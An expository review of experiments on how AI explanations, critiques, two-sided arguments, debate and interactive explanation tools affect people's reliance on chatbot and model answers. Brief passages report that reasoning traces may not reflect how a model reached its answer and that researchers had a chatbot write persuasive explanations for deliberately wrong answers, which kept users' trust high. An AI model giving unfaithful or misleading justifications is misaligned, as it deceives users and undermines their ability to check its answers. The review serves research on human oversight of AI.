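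A pilot on the beer reviews provided early, tentative evidence for two-sided explanations. When the highlights also marked words supporting the other verdict, people were less inclined to follow wrong advice, though they did no better overall.

### When checking is cheap

The best-known exception is a set of maze studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they will often skip it and accept the answer. In five studies with 731 people, each maze had four possible exits, and an AI whose accuracy was usually 80% named one of them. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went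 through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference on small and medium ones (10 × 10 and 25 × 25). Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help at any size, presumably because following them is about as tedious as solving the maze. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

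Final accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so general suspicion of the AI probably doesn't explain the drop. The AI was right 80% of the time, and distrusting all its answers would have lowered accuracy. The improvement also came without cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer.

But in these experiments, anyone who looked closely could see the fault in every wrong answer, such as a path going through a wall. The chatbot's case for ibuprofen has no such fault, because each of its statements is true.

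*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Mazes suit this purpose because a route is slow to find but quick to check. The format of the explanation matters much less. For example, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to say that the film was terrible.

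Fok's evidence is a table of 29 combinations of study and task. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow this, and people with the AI did better than either alone in only three, where they also did so without explanations. However, Fok sorted the studies already knowing their results, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is a matter of degree. In two of the five successes, people could also interact with the explanation, which may itself have helped.

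If the claim is even roughly right, explanations have limited use in many of the settings where people most want them. For example, nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay next year. Looking for bad reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer, since a system can give credible reasons for a wrong answer, and a reader who rejects every answer with a bad explanation will reject some correct ones.

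Choosing between options is harder still. Fok imagines a maze with three exits and asks which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok conjectures that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to each exit. Likewise, when someone is choosing a painkiller, a list of ibuprofen's merits doesn't show whether paracetamol would be safer.

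Fok also objects to treating every accepted error as a mistake by the user. Suppose an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. If the person is unsure, follows the AI and happens to accept one of its rare errors, the standard score counts this as over-reliance, even though following the AI was sensible. Fok would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. This judges people more fairly, but researchers still need the usual measure to find out how many errors people accept.

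### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these reasons in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with replies from a fictional model called Theta. A typical question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta got half of the questions wrong. Its replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

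The table below shows the acceptance and follow-up rates from Kim and colleagues, along with d′ and c, which are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas given earlier.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
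| Response bias (c) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Wrote a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

The first column shows that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The experiment therefore tests a hard case, in which the AI's error often matches what the user would have guessed.

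Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which is small enough to be chance on its own, but it also rose with sources, by 8.7 points. Explanations mostly changed people's bias (c), which shifted toward acceptance both with and without sources. They had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′), which rose a little without sources and fell a little with them.

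Sources helped more than explanations did. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so people got better at telling them apart, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links chatbots supply.

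People shown both explanations and sources accepted more right answers than people shown sources alone, but also more wrong ones. If these acceptance rates stayed the same for a more accurate system, showing both would give better final answers whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Many chatbots would exceed that accuracy on ordinary factual questions, so these results don't imply that designers should remove explanations and keep only the links. Users shown both would still accept more of the chatbot's errors than with sources alone.

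The most worrying figures for contesting are in the last row. After a wrong answer, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they wanted to ask when they had seen no explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% when they had seen an explanation. Part of this drop is harmless, because an explanation answers the "why?" that people would ask after a bare "yes". But people were also about as satisfied with the justification when the answer was wrong (5.51 on a seven-point scale) as when it was right (5.52).

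Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the reply on Brazil said "yes", then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not create these contradictions on purpose, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

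### Which flaws readers notice

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could reject an answer without noticing anything wrong with its explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested directly whether readers spot flaws in a reasoning trace. They had a model reason step by step about whether the behavior in 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, was acceptable. They left some traces clean and edited each of the others to contain one kind of flaw: an omission of an important premise or step, a contradiction with something else in the trace, or a hallucinated detail that is not in the scenario.

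Each of 800 participants read a single trace and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of contradictions, 66.3% of hallucinations and only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean traces, so some of the apparent detections must be general suspicion. Allowing for that with the same formula as before, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. (Here it measures how well people tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, rather than wrong answers from right ones.)

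To catch an omission, readers have to think of something that isn't on the page. The case for ibuprofen has this kind of omission. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missed omissions may be less serious, because readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

Models had similar trouble when Park and colleagues gave six of them the same task, catching 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. In one comparison, detection of omissions rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 90% with a prompt that targeted them, but the targeted prompt also led to false alarms on half of the clean traces. Omissions were also the most common fault in traces the models wrote themselves, though that finding relies on the judgment of GPT-5.2, which was one of the six models.

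Readers who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict about as much as readers of traces without flaws did (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who flagged one agreed less, at 3.30. Spotting a flaw may lower agreement, but people who dislike a verdict may also look harder for flaws. People probably notice flaws less often in ordinary use than in this experiment, because every participant was asked whether there was an error before being asked whether they agreed.

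Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Readers flagged errors in 50.4% of traces with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. They conclude that readers scrutinize confident wording less. But these three figures average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed trace, so they seem to include the clean traces. If so, some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, and confident wording may have made readers less willing to flag anything rather than worse at recognizing flaws. This is still bad for a user who is shown a wrong answer, because she is less likely to object.

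### Reasoning written for checking

Ordinary reasoning traces are long and unstructured, so one remedy is to rewrite them for the reader. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried this with school-level math problems. The model divided its reasoning into self-contained steps and labeled each step's goal, premises and partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct that step and have the model redo everything after it.

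Eighty people each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, with either the new format or a standard trace. Those with the new format rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for people with standard traces. Among people who recognized at least one mistake, feedback led to a correct solution 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with the standard trace. Neither the difference in judging solutions nor the difference in correcting them was statistically significant, and the comparison of corrections involves only 37 people.

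Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format ever recognized a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with standard traces, so there is no sign that the new format made people better at checking. Schröppel doesn't test this difference, though, and it is statistically borderline at best, so it would be rash to conclude that the format made them worse.

The most likely reason is the length of the new traces, which were about three times as long because each step had to repeat its context. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory would predict much the same, since a school math problem doesn't take long to solve and reading a thousand-token explanation saves little effort. The format might do better on problems that take much longer to solve than to check. For now, the experiment is mainly a warning about relying on user ratings,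 since people preferred the new format even though it gave them no measurable help.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

All of these experiments test how explanations affect readers. They don't establish whether the explanations are what researchers call faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

A model's explanation is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece comes from a large computation that the user never sees. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but the model may also respond to something in the question that doesn't appear in the trace. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

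Kim and colleagues' materials are a clear example because we know where the answers came from. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers told a chatbot which answer to defend and asked why it was correct. The "yes" on Brazil therefore came from their instruction, but the explanation cited population figures, which didn't support it. Kim and colleagues found these explanations similar to the ones the chatbot gave when they simply asked the question. Deliberately misleading explanations can therefore keep people's trust in wrong outputs high.

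Users often assume that explanations are faithful. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine thought its replies at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout convinced some of them, and the presence of sources convinced others. Three people strongly disagreed, and one of them said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful. Kim and colleagues point out that neither group could have checked, since judging faithfulness is very hard even for developers and harder still without access to the model's internals.

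Fok argues that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. If the chatbot had guessed that ibuprofen was unsafe and then quoted the warning from the warfarin leaflet, the woman could check the leaflet without needing to know how the chatbot had made its guess. But a faithful explanation can be useless to her, as a full list of a large model's numerical weights would be.

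This argument works for someone who can verify the answer and is free to ignore it, but not for the same woman when the insurer refuses to pay for her scan, because she then needs to know the real reason for the refusal. If the explanation gives a lack of physiotherapy as the reason, but the model's output depended on the scan wrongly recorded in her file, she could complete six weeks of exercises and get the same refusal again.

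## Experiments on critiques and counterarguments written by models

Park and colleagues found that readers often miss what an explanation leaves out. A written critique could help by stating the missing point. The woman on warfarin would read that ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding, and wouldn't have to think of it herself.

A critique helps people contest an output only if the critic finds the fault and readers take a sound objection more seriously than a spurious one. The source of the critique may also matter. In some experiments a model criticizes its own answer, in others a separate model does, and in debate studies two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges.

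### How a model criticizes its own answer

To produce a self-critique, a model first answers a question, then receives the question and its answer with an instruction to list the answer's faults. The list goes to the user, or back to the model for a rewrite. A developer can prompt an ordinary chatbot to do this, or train a model on examples of good critiques.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries of short texts. Each model learned several tasks from human examples: writing a summary, judging whether a summary has a flaw, describing the flaw in a critique, judging whether a critique is valid, and rewriting the summary. In one example, the text was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique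 was that it should mention the video game, and the rewritten summary did.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. When a person had written a deliberately misleading summary, people with critiques also found the planted flaw 50% more often. The model was criticizing a person's writing in that case, so the second result isn't about self-critique. Participants in both cases were asked to look for flaws, and the number they found doesn't show whether the critiques also made them suspicious of good summaries.

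The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries. This helped more than simply asking for a better summary, provided the system generated several critiques and kept the best. The small models didn't improve. If a model revises without showing the critique, the user has less to read, but she never learns that there was a doubt. If a bad critique leads the model to drop a correct warning, she can't object because she never saw it.

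### Why a model may miss its own errors

The most obvious limit on self-critique is that the model's answer and its critique draw on the same information. If a chatbot has no information about the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, reviewing its own answer won't reveal that interaction.

A model can also have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model could carry on writing. Tsui then measured how often the model reached the right answer in each version:

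- Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of zero means the model does equally well in both versions, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that don't write out reasoning before they answer. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

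Tsui traces much of this to training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that almost never contain words like "wait" or "hold on", so the models get few examples of mistakes being corrected. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off from 12% to 87%, slightly higher than with reasoning on. Training another model on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

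Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, so this failure matters mostly where a system answers without reasoning first. Tsui's main test also measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted. Asking the model to list faults gives it a much stronger cue and may well work better.

The 64.5% figure can also make a change of speaker seem likely to catch more real mistakes than it does. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. On these figures, pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation as though a friend had written it would expose at most about one in nine such errors. This takes so little effort that it is worth trying, but it doesn't replace asking a pharmacist.

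A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models distinguished good answers from flawed ones with how well they described the flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between their critiques and their judgments showed no clear sign of narrowing. Saunders and colleagues infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't include in their critiques. If so, a model's judgment that an answer is probably wrong might sometimes be more reliable than the reasons it gives.

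### Objections to answers that are right

A critic that always finds something wrong is not much help. Saunders and colleagues' models would critique even a perfect summary if asked, so the researchers also trained them to estimate whether a summary had any flaws.

CriticGPT, a separate model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT, caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a human and CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

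Even a fairly good critic can raise more mistaken objections than correct ones, because most answers from a good chatbot are right. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a critic objects to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. Then 18 of its 26 objections are mistaken, and users who notice this may start to ignore them. A lack of objection is a more reliable signal here, since 72 of the 74 answers the critic doesn't object to are right.

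An invented fault can also lead someone to the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on supervising AI checks whether people reach the correct verdict, and much less checks whether they have identified the real error. They assembled five sets of long solutions, in fields including medicine, coding and mathematics, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. On some of these tasks, experts outperformed the best models tested.

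If a user only wants to avoid a bad answer, it may not matter much whether the critic's reason is true. The woman would be safe even if a critic talked her out of taking ibuprofen with the false claim that it makes knees swell. But if she is appealing the insurer's refusal to pay for her scan, an invented fault could make the appeal fail, because the insurer only has to show that the objection is wrong and can leave the real error in her file uncorrected.

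### Reasons for and against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether two-sided explanations help people judge a chatbot's answers. The participants were high school graduates, and the questions were hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

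Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one addition: a one-sided explanation, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a two-sided explanation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote the answers and traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations, so the experiment tested a separate critic rather than self-critique.

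The first three rows below come from Palod and colleagues. d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates with the same formulas as before.

| | Answer only | One-sided | Trace | Summary of trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 46.9% |
| False trust | 47.3% | 43.9% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 40.9% |
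| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace had a d′ of 0.57, slightly higher than the 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, and both groups gave the correct verdict about 60% of the time. The group that read summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without explanations, although Palod and colleagues argue that only the two-sided group did. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

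The trace and the two-sided explanation differ mainly in response bias. People shown the two-sided explanation rejected about seven more of every hundred wrong answers than people shown the trace, but also about seven more of every hundred right answers. When half the answers are wrong, overall accuracy is therefore about the same. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for drug interactions but is much less likely for restaurant recommendations.

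The comparison with the answer alone is more favorable to the two-sided explanation. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers overall, so the explanation didn't make people more or less suspicious in general. It seems to have helped them reject more of the incorrect answers and fewer of the correct ones, as a good critique should.

The two-sided explanation's advantage could still be luck. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 points. The two-sided group accepted 7 points fewer wrong answers than either the answer-only group or the trace group. In d′, the two-sided explanation and the trace each beat the answer alone by about one and a half standard errors. These estimates treat every verdict as independent, but each person gave eight, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The paper's main text reports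 no significance tests. It would be worth running a study several times the size, which could settle whether the two-sided explanation beats the bare answer.

One reason for the modest effect may be the quality of the objections. The prompt told DeepSeek V3 to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not, regardless of the model's own assessment. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the case against it mostly lists mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve the result or getting a sign wrong, but the solution contains none of them. Since every answer comes with objections, their presence doesn't help the reader tell whether the answer is wrong, and she has to judge how good they are. With a hard integral, that may take nearly as much skill as solving it.

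The effect of the explanations also seemed to depend on how well people knew the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, 64% of verdicts were correct with the two-sided explanation and 47% with only the answer. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the two-sided explanation (57%) did no better than the trace (59%) or its summary (57%), though all three beat the answer alone (47%). People who said they knew the solution at once did best with no explanation (80%) and worst with the two-sided one (62%). Each of these subgroups has even fewer verdicts, so the figures are only suggestive, but it is plausible that an invented objection would mostly harm people who were right to begin with.

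Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For the one-sided explanation, 83% said yes, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. The one-sided explanation was rated highest even though DeepSeek V3, which wrote it, had no part in producing the answers. The trace came from the model that produced them, though it isn't always a faithful record of how the model did so.

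When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and only 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. With the two-sided explanation, people who found it helpful were correct more often than those who didn't (64% against 51%). This is an advantage if a company chooses explanations by user ratings, since it would otherwise tend to pick the ones that mislead people.

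### Two models arguing

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote both sides in a single pass, so neither side answered the other. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a person decides which is right. Researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI systems on questions they couldn't check themselves, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

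In the usual comparison, "consultancy", a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time by design. This resembles a chatbot giving a one-sided explanation, except that the person can ask it questions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with advice from a single model on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, for example about how well homemade masks block droplets. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the single adviser, and could cite sources in every role. Participants gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument, and could question the models along the way.

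Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, over 448 sessions each. The advantage of debate was largest for people with mainstream views (71% with debate, 56% with a single adviser). The 4.7-point difference for skeptics was not statistically significant.

The sessions with a single adviser show how one-sided advice works on people who already have an opinion:

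| First verdict | Adviser's position | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

In the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, the second row is relative self-reliance and the third is relative AI reliance. About half of the people who started with the right verdict gave it up when the adviser argued against it. In the last row the person and the AI share the same mistake, and only 19% of those sessions ended with the right verdict. (That any did is a little surprising, since nobody had argued for it.)

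Together, these rows imply that people sided with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. This corresponds to a d′ of 0.67 and a strong bias toward acceptance (c = −0.66). Someone with the same d′ and no bias would have been right about 63% of the time. With debate, people were right 70% of the time, so debate probably did more than make them less deferential. Part of the reason may be that two debaters supply more evidence than one adviser.

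People's confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure someone was and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the single adviser. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after talking to one adviser.

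These results depend on the adviser being wrong half the time. If people kept accepting right and wrong advice at these rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them with more correct verdicts than the debates did. Most people consult a chatbot because they expect it to be more reliable than that. Debate is therefore most promising when the chatbot is unreliable or an error would have serious consequences, but users can't always tell when that is the case.

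*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on less familiar subjects, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the central comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single advocate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single advocate.

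One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The first debater argued, correctly, that the United States had banned such flights and held back an existing market. The second argued that nobody had yet built a supersonic aircraft reliable enough for commercial use, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Someone who had never heard of Concorde could easily have believed this, but the first debater had already brought it up.

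Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among those with a single advocate, 16 people corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a right answer, so accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. This is a bad result for contesting, since people who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to challenge it.

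The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and 10 points behind the other group, so it had more errors to correct. It ended with 53 of 92 answers right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Its final lead over the single-advocate group was 9 points, a little more than one standard error. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 result is stronger evidence that debate helps because it comes from more sessions, although only 68 people took part.

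To test whether people could use what they had learned, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not significantly better than chance. They suggest that the benefit carries over, because this group ended up about as accurate as the group that answered the question under debate. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment is too imprecise to show whether it does.

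Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from having a model read a debate on people's behalf and report the winner. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite significant. The small open-source models did no better or got worse. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

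Earlier debate studies also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' review, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long story. Debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. This fits Fok's argument about verification, since quotations give the judge firmer evidence than rhetoric.

### Critiques of critiques

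A critique may be wrong, so someone has to check it, and a model can write a critique of the critique too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that each further level of critique should be easier to judge than the one before it. For example, deciding whether a reviewer is right about line 12 of a long proof may be easier than reviewing the whole proof.

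They first tested this with 32 graduates who reviewed one another's work. On high school mathematics, people answering alone were right 66% of the time. People who compared two such answers and then gave their own were right 83% of the time, and people who also saw two of those comparisons were right 91% of the time. Extra effort explains some of this improvement, because each level builds on all the work before it. But a majority vote among five people answering alone was right only 82% of the time, so the reviewing also helped.

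The same people then reviewed the work of two versions of the model Qwen2.5, each of which answered harder questions, criticized its own answers, and criticized those critiques. This is one of the few tests with people in which a model criticizes itself. The table gives the share of questions that people got right in three of the four combinations of test and model.

| | Model's own answers | People alone | With two answers | Plus two critiques | Plus two critiques of critiques |
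|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing two answers, before any critique appeared. With the large model's answers to the mathematics questions, people's scores rose from 44% to 69%, which was higher than the model's own score. Adding the model's critiques raised them to 70%. The percentages are consistent with tests of 64 questions, so the critiques added one more correct answer. The small model's critiques added two in mathematics and five in English.

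The next level of critique lowered accuracy in all three rows, by one to three questions. Those drops are too small to prove harm, but they don't support the idea that each level makes judging easier when a model writes the critiques. Wen and colleagues also found that models were poor at these higher levels of criticism.

Comparing two answers is the easiest part of this procedure, and anyone can do it by asking a chatbot the same question twice. If the woman gets one reply that ibuprofen is fine and another that she should avoid it, she knows that she needs to check, although two matching replies could contain the same mistake. The full procedure is much less practical, because people at every level spent about 17 to 25 minutes on each question, longer than it would take to phone the pharmacist.

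## Experiments on explanations that users steer themselves

A critique covers only the points its author included, which may not be what worries the woman on warfarin. A user-steered explanation lets her pursue that concern. Researchers have built systems that let people question the AI, edit the reasons behind an answer, or correct what the system has inferred about them.

People generally like being able to steer explanations. But in the largest experiment described here, people who could question the AI accepted more of its wrong answers than people who got no explanation.

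### Questioning an AI about a loan

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. Each application listed eleven facts, such as income, loan amount and credit history. People first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their decision. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications.

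There were five groups of about 61 people. One saw only the recommendation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, each on its own tab:

- how a given fact affects the model's predictions in general
- which facts counted most for this applicant
- the smallest change that would flip the recommendation
- the path through a decision tree that led to it
- a "what if" tool that reran the model on an edited application

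A third group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by picking questions from buttons and menus. The fourth group's chatbot also steered people back to the three facts that had mattered most in their first decision, so that they would compare their reasons with the AI's. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and wrote up the result.

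The first five rows below come from He and colleagues, and the rest are derived from them. Because the AI was right 70% of the time, the agreement rate equals 0.7H + 0.3F and final accuracy equals 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F), where H and F are again the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that people accepted. Solving these equations gives H and F, from which d′ and c are calculated.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steering chat | GPT-4 chat |
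|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Right answers accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
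| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Every kind of explanation made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong recommendations as for right ones. People in all five groups scored below the 70% they would have got by accepting every recommendation.

The rise in agreement is far too large to be due to chance. The differences in accuracy are not quite significant (p = .059), so the negative d′ for the GPT-4 chat may be partly due to chance. But people who used the chat also kept their own correct answers significantly less often than people with the dashboard, even though both groups had the same explanation methods. That comparison calls for caution because He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan, and because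 only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, so each person's self-reliance score depends on three cases at most.

This result is especially disappointing because people had a "what if" tool. They could rerun the model with one fact changed as often as they liked, which should expose a bad reason. But the tool only shows what the model would do with, for example, a different income. The user still has to decide whether the model's decision is right, and nobody can verify a loan decision on the spot.

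### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you understand how something works in more detail than you do. For example, most people think they know how a zipper works until somebody asks them to explain it. Similarly, someone who has read several explanations of a model may overestimate how well she understands it and stop looking for mistakes.

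The experiment provides some indirect support for this. People who reported better understanding and more trust also tended to over-rely more. He and colleagues compared the three facts that each person named as most important with the facts that had actually counted most in the model, and the match was significantly worse in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with explanations. So these people agreed with the AI very often, but for reasons less like the AI's own. (A poor match isn't always a misunderstanding, since a person may know what the model relies on and think it should have relied on something else.)

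But the experiment did not measure the illusion. A direct test would have people rate their understanding, explain how the model works, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in their ratings would be good evidence of an illusion. Without that test, other explanations are about as plausible. GPT-4's fluent writing may have persuaded people, or they may have felt they had checked enough after an hour of asking questions.

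The paper's abstract also claims that the chat gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but the paper's test of that hypothesis found no significant difference.

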